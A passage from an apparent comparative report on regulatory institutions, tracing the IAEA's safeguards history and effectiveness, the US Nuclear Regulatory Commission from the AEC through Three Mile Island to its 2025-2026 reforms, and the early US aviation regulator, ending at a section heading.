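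Ralph Bunche, a senior United Nations official, remarked that the Cold War raged more violently in the agency's board than in the United Nations. In 1960 the Soviet Union also used the agency as a place of exile for Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's former foreign minister. It sent him to Vienna as its representative because Khrushchev didn't want him back in Moscow and the Netherlands had refused to have him as ambassador.

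The contest to succeed Cole in 1961 was just as bitter. Western governments backed Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist. The Soviet Union first proposed a Bulgarian and then supported Indonesia's ambassador. Eklund won by 46 votes to 16, with five abstentions, and the Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, walked out. He announced that his government would have no contact with Eklund and that he would not answer Eklund's letters.

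### The agency at three

In 1960 the IAEA had almost no inspection work and no general rules for inspections. A year earlier, western members had overcome Soviet and Indian resistance and started safeguards, but only on three tons of natural uranium that Canada had supplied to Japan. The agency had taken two years to hire its first inspector and did not carry out its first inspection until 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's review of *Inspectors for Peace*.

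Its scientific work was in better shape. Thirteen members offered 140 fellowships in 1958 for training in nuclear science. The United States gave $600,000 for a laboratory outside Vienna, as much as the agency had set aside for it in its 1959 and 1960 budgets. The laboratory opened in 1961 and soon sent radioactive samples to hospitals and other laboratories, which used them to calibrate their instruments. This work was useful, but other United Nations bodies were already doing some of it.

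The agency also missed out on a more important job, monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. In 1958, experts from eight countries proposed an international body to do this. The agency was an obvious candidate because its statute already endorsed international inspection. But Western governments, especially the American one, insisted that it deal only with peaceful activities, and they didn't consider checking a test ban to be one.

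A reasonable observer in 1960 would probably have forecast that the agency would survive, since governments rarely dissolve treaty organisations, but that it would remain a small provider of technical aid with an inspection service few countries used. Fischer reports that people were asking whether it had been sensible to create an elaborate new body mainly for services that existing agencies could offer. He saw only a "faint sign" of better days: Japan had accepted inspections, and one or two other countries might follow. The agency did survive, but its inspections came to be used more widely than the observer would have expected.

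### Why Moscow changed its mind

Around 1961, Soviet officials described safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists had spun to throttle the nuclear progress of developing countries. But after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two superpowers began to look for common ground on nuclear arms control. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China tested one in 1964, which made it easier to imagine a world with many nuclear powers. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted that, and inspections by the IAEA, which both already belonged to, were one way to prevent it.

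In 1963 the Soviet Union supported extending safeguards to larger reactors. At about the same time, the United States began handing the inspections under its bilateral deals to the agency. Emelyanov's boycott of Eklund also ended. Moscow came to value Eklund highly and backed his reappointment four times.

The agency's inspection rules then expanded quickly. It issues them as numbered information circulars, or INFCIRCs.

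| Rules | What they covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 (1961) | Small reactors, producing up to 100 megawatts of heat | Large power reactors and the plants that make or reprocess fuel |
| INFCIRC/66 (1965, extended in 1966 and 1968) | Reactors of any size and, later, fuel plants | Anything outside the particular plants and material named in an agreement |
| INFCIRC/153 (agreed in 1971) | All nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities | In practice, places the country had not declared |
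| INFCIRC/540, the Additional Protocol (1997) | More information about a country's nuclear industry, and access to more places at short notice | Countries that choose not to accept it |

The biggest change was the move from the INFCIRC/66 inspection rules to INFCIRC/153. Under the older rules, a country could admit inspectors to a reactor it had imported while running a home-built one that they never saw. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which governments approved in 1968 and took effect in 1970, closed this gap for its members. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. All other members had to agree not to build them and to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology.

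This was a mandate shift, even though the agency's statute still listed the same functions. In 1957 its founders expected it to inspect mainly the plants and fuel it helped supply. After 1970 it had to inspect the entire civilian nuclear industry of every treaty member without nuclear weapons, including plants it had not helped build. Meanwhile, the fuel bank had faded away, though no one had formally abolished it.

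### The agency at fifteen

By 1972 the agency had become the inspector for a worldwide treaty. Eklund was in his third term, with the support of both superpowers. A committee of member states had spent 1970 and 1971 writing the new inspection rules, and the agency was negotiating agreements based on them, one country at a time. Meeting in private, which India and the Soviet bloc had opposed in the early years, had helped the board make decisions reasonably quickly.

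Much of the agency's new role had yet to be put into practice. West Germany, Italy and Japan, which had some of the largest civilian nuclear industries outside the nuclear-armed states, had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Euratom had not yet settled how its inspectors would share the work with the agency's. The staff still worked in a former hotel on Vienna's Ringstrasse, which remained their temporary headquarters until 1979. An observer in 1972 could see that the agency's job was far more important than it had been in 1960, but could not yet tell how well the agency would do it.

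The great powers were responsible for most of this change. The missile crisis and the Chinese bomb changed what Washington and Moscow wanted, the treaty made inspections compulsory, and the Soviet change of policy ended the deadlock on the board. The agency's staff could not have caused any of these changes. The test-ban episode suggests that readiness alone would not have been enough. By one account of the time, the agency had safeguards staff ready for that job, but the western powers refused to give it to them. When the United Nations approved a comprehensive test-ban treaty in 1996, negotiators again chose to set up a separate organisation.

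Still, by the time the great powers needed an inspectorate, the agency's staff had worked out rules for small reactors and tried them on a few willing countries, so the treaty's negotiators could name an existing one. Eklund's long service also helped. Fischer observes that a director general gains influence over time because delegates come and go while the director general usually stays. He says this influence is greatest in an emergency and smallest when the leading countries have settled on a hard line. The quarrels of the first four years don't seem to have contributed to the agency's later strength. The crises that gave it more authority happened elsewhere, in Cuba and at the French and Chinese test sites.

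### Iraq and North Korea

The agency's worst failure came in its fourth decade, when it missed a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, where they found the declared material in order. Some of the weapons work was taking place in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the United Nations Security Council gave them the right to search almost anywhere.

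Iraq had found a gap in the system, because inspectors checked what a government listed but did not look for what it left out. Member states had designed inspections that way, partly to protect their industries from intrusion. The agency had done much of its assigned job correctly but missed the most important things Iraq had left off its list.

The agency did better a year later. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion, but the agency's analysis of samples from the plant indicated that North Korea had done so several times. When the inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. The inspectors had no means of stopping the violation they had found, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

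Fischer observed that governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the agency at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well, and were ready to give it a larger role when something went badly wrong. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 led these governments to strengthen the agency's work on reactor safety. The discoveries in Iraq and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires a government to report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and collect dust, which a laboratory can test for traces of secret nuclear work.

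The reform did not satisfy everyone. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds that the agency detected only North Korea's violation among the cases he considers. He partly blames the dual mandate. The agency promotes nuclear power, guards against military use and works on safety without clear priorities, and conflicting goals can slow the adoption of better inspection tools. He also doubts that the system could react quickly enough if a country diverted material from a civilian plant to a weapon.

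### Iran

Iran has tested both the old rules and the new ones. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and the agency then investigated and found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. As in Iraq, the first public exposure came from outside the agency, but this time inspectors documented much of the programme without a war first giving them access.

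The inspectors' access has depended on politics ever since. A 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers gave them wider access in Iran than in almost any other country. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and Iran later began to exceed the agreement's limits and cut back the inspectors' access. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, well above what power reactors need and close to weapons grade.

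In June 2025 the board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed nine days later. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. Just before the attacks, the agency had estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for several bombs after further enrichment. In November it still could not verify where the material was. The inspectors had performed well while they had access, as the precision of their last estimate shows, but they lost that access once Iran and its opponents were at war.

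### Did the inspections keep countries from building weapons?

The agency has survived for nearly seventy years, so it clearly meets the first measure of effectiveness. Its record at its task is mixed. It has been good at tracking declared material, and it has become better at finding hidden nuclear work since the 1990s. Its effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is harder to judge.

The raw record looks good. *Durable institution under fire* calls it remarkable that only nine countries have nuclear weapons after fifty years of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty's safeguards. This is true, but it makes the record look slightly better than it is, because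 North Korea obtained plutonium while it was still a member.

The agency's promotional work may undermine its inspections. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) compared the technical aid countries received from the agency with their weapons activity over several decades. It found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the making and processing of reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. If the aid caused the pursuit, combining promotion with inspection does real harm. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for this kind of help, and statistics can only partly separate the two explanations. Most of the agency's aid is also much less sensitive, such as help with using radiation and isotopes.

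Hymans (2011), by contrast, contends that civil nuclear cooperation can seriously hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons, even though it spreads technical knowledge. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds forces that counter the temptation to turn a civilian programme into a military one, and attributes them largely to policies that worried governments adopted. On that view, the fear that nuclear power would spread the bomb partly prevented it from doing so. Inspections are one of the policies that this fear produces, so it is misleading to judge the agency's aid without considering its inspections.

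Research on the treaty itself faces a similar problem. Some countries joined because they had no interest in nuclear weapons, so the treaty changed nothing for them. Others wanted weapons but joined under pressure from allies, then found that inspections made cheating too risky. The two groups look alike from outside, particularly because a government that secretly wants weapons will try to seem uninterested. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore credit the treaty with stopping countries that never wanted weapons.

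Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty, then matched members with non-members that looked very similar in a given year. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members, nearly six times as high. Of 13 earlier statistical studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

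CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but not proof. Matching can balance only traits that researchers can measure, and they cannot measure a leader's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that the effect of such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. There have also been few weapons programmes, and governments hide their start and end dates, so reclassifying a few cases can change the findings.

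Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of belonging to the treaty, not of inspections alone. Members also face pressure from allies, the threat of sanctions and the embarrassment of being caught. The agency probably deserves some credit, because other governments can punish cheating only if they learn of it. But they must also be willing to act, and *Durable institution under fire* points out that the treaty had its successes while two superpowers, and later the United States alone, dominated world politics. Now that power is spread among more countries, the support that turned a struggling aid office into an inspectorate may be harder to find.

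## Did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's early crises make it a better regulator?

The crises that gave the IAEA more authority mostly happened elsewhere, but the NRC's worst crisis took place at a reactor it had licensed, four years after the agency opened. Two official inquiries then found the agency poorly managed. American reactors became much safer and more reliable over the following two decades, though it is less clear how much the NRC contributed.

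### Why Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety, much as American aviation regulators did for flying. In 1956 the AEC's chairman told Congress that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, before the AEC had finished reviewing it. The AEC then granted the construction permit, although its advisory committee of reactor experts had found too little information to conclude that the plant could run safely. Part of the fuel later melted, but no radiation escaped. This account comes from *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), written for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a non-profit that favours building more reactors.

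The AEC did itself more harm in 1971. Reactors have emergency systems that flood the core with water if it loses its coolant. When researchers in Idaho tested this on a model core 9 inches long, steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had caused the leak. A real core was 144 inches long and the model differed from it in other ways, so the tests didn't prove that the real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, and even withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It had also moved money from safety research on existing reactors to a new type it wanted to develop. This account comes from the NRC's short history of itself, by its historians J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failings of the agency's predecessor.

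Utilities complained instead that the AEC worked too slowly. Its licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in the 1960s while its staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. After the oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could speed up licensing. People who wanted stricter regulation and people who wanted quicker permits therefore both had a reason to break up the AEC. In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that did so (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). A separate agency took over energy research and development, and the NRC opened in January 1975.

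The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and power to license reactors, so unlike the IAEA and the AI institutes, it could do its job on the day it opened. The change was still a mandate shift, because the new commissioners had the final say on safety and no development programme to protect. But many of their staff had learned the job under the old mandate.

### Browns Ferry and the odds of an accident

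In March 1975, two months after the NRC opened, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks near electrical cables. The insulation caught fire and burned for more than seven hours, nearly disabling one reactor's safety equipment. Designers had given reactors backup systems so that no single breakdown would be dangerous, but one fire could damage the cables for several systems at once.

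That October the NRC published WASH-1400, a study of how likely a severe accident was. The AEC had commissioned it in 1972 from a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. The NRC describes it as the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, an attempt to calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that could lead to it.

Rasmussen's team used fault trees. An analyst starts with the event to avoid, such as a melted core, and works backward through everything that would have to go wrong, down to pumps and valves whose failure rates engineers can estimate. The analyst multiplies the chances of two failures if both must happen, and adds them if either would be enough. Adding is accurate enough when the chances are small.

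Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe break drains a reactor's coolant once in 1,000 years. The core then melts only if the emergency cooling also fails, which happens if both its pumps fail or their shared power supply does. Each pump fails one time in 100, so both fail one time in 10,000. The power supply fails one time in 1,000.

chance that emergency cooling fails = 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011

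chance of a melted core each year = 0.001 × 0.0011 = 0.0000011

That is about one in 900,000. But multiplying the two pumps' chances of failure assumes they fail independently. If whatever stops one pump always stops the other, as a cable fire might, they fail together one time in 100. The combined chance then rises tenfold, to about one in 90,000, although no part has become less reliable.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a melted core at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's executive summary presented nuclear power as less risky than fires, dam failures and air crashes, and critics inside and outside the NRC objected that the data didn't support the comparison. In 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The committee reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. In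 January 1979 the commissioners withdrew their full endorsement of the summary.

They were right about the summary. But according to later analysis that Longstreth and colleagues cite, the study had also pointed to the kind of accident that was about to happen. The NRC and the industry were still worrying mainly about breaks in large pipes.

### The agency at three

In January 1978 the NRC looked secure. It had a statute and an experienced staff, and no commercial reactor could run without its licence. Its troubles seemed fairly ordinary. It had gone through three chairmen in three years, the Browns Ferry fire had embarrassed it, and one of its engineers, Robert Pollard, had resigned in 1976, warning publicly about safety. Utilities still wanted faster licensing, and opponents of nuclear power doubted that the staff it had inherited from the AEC had changed.

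A sensible observer would probably have forecast that the NRC would survive, license reactors competently and spend much of its time arguing about delays. The NRC did survive, but the forecast that it would be competent held for only a little over a year.

The best evidence against that forecast was in operating records that few outsiders would have read. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and an operator closed a backup valve in time. No part of the NRC was responsible for collecting such incidents and making sure other plants learned from them. Someone judging the agency by its leadership and legal powers would have missed this weakness.

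### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and coolant poured out of the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the instruments were confusing and the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing water, so they reduced the cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted.

The NRC handled the next few days badly. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel might burn or explode. News of his worry spread before his staff had worked out whether this was possible, and about 144,000 people left the area over five days. The staff then established that the vessel contained too little oxygen for an explosion.

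The containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. The political damage was much greater, and one poll found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new reactors than favoured it. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), Walker calls the accident the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation.

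### What the inquiries changed

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission blamed the regulator as well as the plant's owner. The company's operator training had met the NRC's standards, but those standards were "shallow", as Time's *Energy* reported that autumn. The commission also found that some senior staff still had the AEC's promotional outlook, nearly five years after Congress had taken promotion away. It concluded that the NRC lacked the organisation and management it needed to pursue safety effectively, and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator who would answer to the president. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980 and also favoured a single administrator.

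Carter kept the five-member commission and left major decisions to it. His 1980 reorganisation plan dealt with the confusion of March 1979 by giving the chairman more control over the staff and sole charge in an emergency.

Day-to-day regulation changed more. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It tightened its rules for training, testing and licensing operators, and encouraged utilities to use simulators. It also set up an office to review operating data from every plant, a safeguard that had been missing after the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. Utilities also had to plan to evacuate everyone within ten miles of a reactor.

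Some of these reforms began before the accident. The AEC tried placing resident inspectors, who work at a plant full time, at two sites in 1974, and the NRC decided in 1977 to expand the scheme. After the accident, the NRC put at least two at every plant. The accident seems to have sped up this reform, which the agency already wanted, and to have led to others it had neglected, such as the data office.

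A crisis can also endanger an agency. Wellock and Boyle end their history in the early 1980s, when the NRC survived an attempt to dismantle it.

### The agency at fifteen

By 1990 the NRC oversaw about 100 reactors and had almost no new ones to license. Its staff spent far more time inspecting plants than they had before the Three Mile Island accident, and in 1987 they issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. They had also granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors since 1980, most of which utilities had begun building in the 1970s. No American power reactor had suffered another accident like Three Mile Island.

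The agency still had obvious weaknesses. In 1985 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant lost all water supply to its steam generators, partly because its owner had neglected backup pumps. The NRC estimated that year that poor maintenance had directly caused more than 35% of the abnormal events it had reported to Congress over the previous decade. The agency did not adopt a maintenance rule until 1991, and the industry still opposed the rule.

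Few people were happy with the NRC. In a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that its constant new orders distracted them from running reactors safely. Social scientists whom the NRC hired in 1982 found that its staff judged plants subjectively and without enough training. When the NRC proposed in 1990 to exempt some very weakly radioactive materials from its controls, people at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges. An observer might reasonably have concluded that the NRC had become stricter and better informed since 1978, but not that it was more popular or that its inspectors were consistent.

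### Who made the reactors safer?

The industry's record improved. The NRC recorded about 2.4 "significant events", its term for serious safety incidents, per reactor in 1985 and 0.1 in 1997. Reactors also ran more of the time. Their capacity factor, which is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all year, was just over 60% in the 1980s, compared with 68% in France and Japan. By 2000 it had begun to exceed 90%. Owners can raise the capacity factor by putting off repairs, so a high one doesn't prove that a plant is safe. But delayed repairs are unlikely to explain the rise across the industry, because serious incidents fell at the same time.

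The NRC's rules are one possible cause. Another is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in December 1979. Its teams, partly staffed with experts from other companies, inspected plants and graded them confidentially, and the chief executives then learned how their plants compared. Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the industry's reason for cooperating, which was that an accident at the worst-run plant could end nuclear power for the whole industry. An engineer from a well-run plant could also show a struggling one how to improve, whereas a government inspector could only tell it that it had broken a rule.

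But Rees did not think INPO could have done this alone. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company's leadership changed only then. Peer pressure seems to have worked partly because the companies knew that the NRC could impose harsher penalties.

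Ownership may have mattered too. For decades, regulated utilities had owned every American power reactor and earned a return that depended little on how efficiently they ran it. From the late 1990s, they sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies operating in competitive power markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same years, and found that safety improved after the sales. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse following deregulation*, Hausman (2014) wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved. A plant earns nothing while it is shut down after an incident, so owners in a competitive market have a strong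 reason to prevent one.

The NRC regulated both groups of reactors, so its rules cannot easily explain the difference between them. The sales cannot explain the earlier improvement, because most of the fall in significant events came before they began. Three Mile Island frightened both the NRC and the utilities, and in no country did only the regulator or only the industry respond, so their effects are hard to separate. The NRC probably deserves a good share of the credit for the improvement in the 1980s, both for its own rules and for giving INPO's advice some force.

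### Too strict and too lenient

A threat to its budget prompted the NRC's next big reform. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin, working for the industry, reported that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41% said the NRC had retaliated when a plant refused such a request. Utilities stood to benefit from that finding, but the NRC's inspector general confirmed part of the criticism a year later, reporting that inspectors did not clearly understand how to focus on the most important risks.

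Employees at the Millstone plant in Connecticut complained that the NRC was too lenient. For years, their company had moved its entire reactor core into a storage pool during refuelling, although the rules allowed only a third, and the NRC had known about this and done nothing. An internal review found that the danger was low, but the agency responded by enforcing every rule strictly. Its inspector general then criticised it for pursuing trivial violations.

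In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its regulation on risk and results. In 2000, after trials at eight reactors, the agency introduced an inspection system that grades each problem by its importance to safety, and it uses the grades to decide how to respond. The industry liked the system, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had often criticised the NRC. The reform relied on the methods of WASH-1400, which the agency had used only cautiously for two decades.

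Two years later, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining about three eighths of an inch thick still held back the coolant. The NRC had asked owners of similar reactors to check the nozzles in the lid for cracks by the end of 2001, but had let Davis-Besse run for six weeks past that deadline. The NRC's inspector general said the agency had considered the cost of a shutdown instead of putting safety first. The commissioners called this criticism unfair, because their staff hadn't known about the corrosion when they allowed the delay.

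That is a reasonable defence of the delay, but not of the inspections. An NRC task force found that the agency had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, sent inspectors elsewhere, and left resident inspector jobs at the plant unfilled for long periods. The agency had improved its rules after 1979, but it could still miss a serious problem at a plant that had already had two well-known failures.

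### Did the NRC make reactors too expensive?

Two New England plants illustrate the case against the NRC. Yankee Rowe cost about $39 million, or about $220 per kilowatt of capacity, and received its operating licence in 1960, four years after its owners first applied. Seabrook cost over $6 billion, or about $5,200 per kilowatt, and the same process took 17 years, ending in 1990. Consumer prices rose more than fourfold in those thirty years, so Seabrook's real cost per kilowatt was about five times Yankee Rowe's.

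New rules can raise costs even when each one is cheap, because a utility may have to rebuild something it has just finished. Delay also raises costs, since a company that borrows $1 billion at 10% interest and waits an extra five years for its licence owes about $1.6 billion before it can sell any electricity. Ivan Selin, who chaired the NRC in the early 1990s, accepted that the agency had contributed to the rising cost of operating and maintaining plants.

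The NRC's defenders can answer that the trend began before the agency existed. Waits for permits nearly tripled under the AEC, and reactor orders were slowing before Three Mile Island. State governments also caused some of the delay. New York refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed never to run it.

Later experience gives the defenders better evidence. By 2010, utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, and Congress had given the NRC more money and staff to handle the applications. Then cheap shale gas and a recession removed much of the demand. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a think tank's count that only two plants had won approval under the 1989 licensing rules. That count seems to reflect construction more than approval, since the NRC licensed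 eight projects between 2012 and 2018 and utilities finished only one, at Vogtle in Georgia. A licence was evidently not enough to get the other seven built. Longstreth and colleagues still list regulatory practices, along with a shortage of skilled workers and weak suppliers, among the reasons new reactors became costlier and riskier to build. The NRC almost certainly raised costs, but it is hard to show that it was the main reason utilities stopped building.

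### A new mission

Congress has since moved partway back toward the AEC's old mandate. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 passed with large majorities from both parties and required the NRC to update its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the safe use of nuclear energy. In January 2025, the agency adopted a mission statement under which it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use" of nuclear technology. This mandate shift is limited, since the NRC does not fund or develop reactors as the AEC did, but the agency now has to consider a reactor's benefits as well as its dangers.

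President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of holding back nuclear power by guarding against remote risks. He ordered a complete revision of the agency's rules, with proposals due in nine months and final versions in 18. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the commissioners, although a statute had protected the NRC as an organisation for fifty years. No president had dismissed an NRC commissioner before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

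The agency had more than 25 rule changes under way by mid-2026. In March it finished Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors that Congress had requested in 2019. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that probabilistic risk assessment is central to this route, whereas the older routes mostly used it as a supplement. The final rule also left out the familiar requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", although the agency's general radiation limits still apply.

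In October the NRC approved a rule that lets licence applicants reuse data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tested. It was due to take effect 30 days after official publication. Applicants must still meet the same safety requirements and explain how their plant differs from the one tested (ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*). Opponents feared that the NRC would rely on other departments' judgments and that some of the data would be classified. A rule published in November sets strict deadlines for hearings in which people challenge a licence (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)).

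Another November rule, due to take effect in February 2027 unless it draws serious objections, reduces the role of the advisory committee that had raised doubts about Fermi 1. The committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, so it would still review a reactor as unusual as Fermi 1. But it will no longer regularly review the NRC's safety research, and it will lose its right to propose new rules and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). That could matter because the committee pressed the AEC in the 1960s to study whether a melting core could break through its containment.

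The NRC is making these changes while losing staff. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows" (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*). After Davis-Besse, the NRC's own investigators named staff shortages as one reason its inspectors missed the hole.

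## Why did the United States keep rebuilding its aviation regulator?

The NRC has kept its name and its five commissioners since 1975, but the American aviation regulator took five forms in its first 32 years: a branch of the Commerce Department, a renamed bureau, an independent authority, a pair of separate bodies and finally the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Deadly crashes helped bring about two of these changes. Flying became far safer over the same period, and many of the same people did much the same work throughout.

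### A law the industry wanted

Before 1926, American pilots needed no federal licence, and no federal inspector checked their planes. Aviation's business leaders wanted federal safety standards because they thought the airplane would never reach its full commercial potential without them, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*. Opponents distrusted government interference or preferred to leave regulation to the states. President Coolidge appointed a board, which favoured federal regulation, and he signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The historian Nick Komons called the act perhaps the only genuine legislative achievement of Coolidge's presidency in *Bonfires to Beacons*, as quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*.

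The act required the commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, to promote air commerce as well as make it safe, so the regulator had a dual mandate from the start, as the Atomic Energy Commission later did. Hoover set up an Aeronautics Branch to do both. Its first head, William MacCracken, had helped draft the act and had been general counsel of a company that carried air mail. He knew the industry well but was close to the companies he now regulated.

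### Licences, certificates and beacons

The branch's first regulations took effect at the end of 1926, after its staff had discussed them with pilots, manufacturers, operators and the armed services. Pilots and mechanics in interstate commerce needed licences, and so did their aircraft. Anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine. Pilots also had to pass a medical examination, which private doctors carried out for the branch. The branch had approved 57 doctors by February 1927 and 188 by October.

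Inspectors couldn't study every plane in depth, so the branch certified designs. It checked a manufacturer's drawings and strength calculations for a new model and tested a finished plane. If the model passed, the branch issued a type certificate, which let the manufacturer build more planes to the same design without repeating the whole review. The first certificate, in March 1927, went to a three-seat biplane. By mid-1929 there were 170. The FAA still certifies new designs this way.

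The branch also ran much of the equipment that pilots relied on. In July 1927 it took over the Post Office's air route from New York to San Francisco, where more than 500 electric and gas beacons guided mail pilots at night. It then added radio beacons, which also worked in fog. Each sent two Morse letters, A (a dot and a dash) and N (a dash and a dot), in different directions. On course, a pilot heard a steady tone because the signals filled each other's gaps, while a pilot who drifted to one side heard one letter more clearly.

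In 1928 the branch set up a five-member board to investigate accidents. In the first half of that year there were 390 accidents and 153 deaths, only six of them in scheduled flying. The branch blamed pilots for about 43% of the accidents, engine failure for 17% and weather for 10%. These figures showed where stricter training or better engines might help. But the branch had licensed those pilots, certified many of the planes and run the beacons, so it could be partly at fault for some crashes.

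### The branch at three

In 1929 the branch looked much healthier than the IAEA did at the same age. Its budget had grown from $550,000 in its first year to almost $5.6 million in its third. In January its crews lit the last unlit stretch of the transcontinental route. MacCracken resigned in October, but Clarence Young, who already ran the branch from day to day, replaced him. Hoover, who had created the branch, was now president.

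Congress took the regulator out of the Commerce Department nine years later, although a sensible observer would have forecast steady growth inside it. The regulator's work did keep growing. The observer would also have missed that most of its regulations were open to legal challenge, because the act gave the power to make rules to the commerce secretary, and other people had issued them. Officials had been issuing regulations since 1926 without any central check, and some existed only in letters. The staff knew about the problem but were too busy to fix it until 1937, according to the FAA's historical chronology, an official history that is fairly frank about the regulator's failings.

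### Budget cuts and a new name

The Depression reached the branch late. Its budget peaked at about $10.4 million in fiscal 1932, and two years later the branch could spend only half as much. It cut its inspection staff by 15%, put 14 aircraft into storage and halved the wattage of its rotating beacons to save $75,000 a year. Inspectors stopped travelling from airport to airport, so most applicants had to come to them.

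In July 1934 the branch was renamed the Bureau of Air Commerce, because it already ranked as a bureau and the new name described it better. Congress had made more important changes twelve days earlier. It gave accident investigators the power to compel witnesses to testify, required the commerce secretary to state the probable cause of every fatal accident, and strengthened the secretary's power to make safety rules. From that October, airliners flying at night or over rough country had to be able to stay in the air with one engine dead.

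### The death of Senator Cutting

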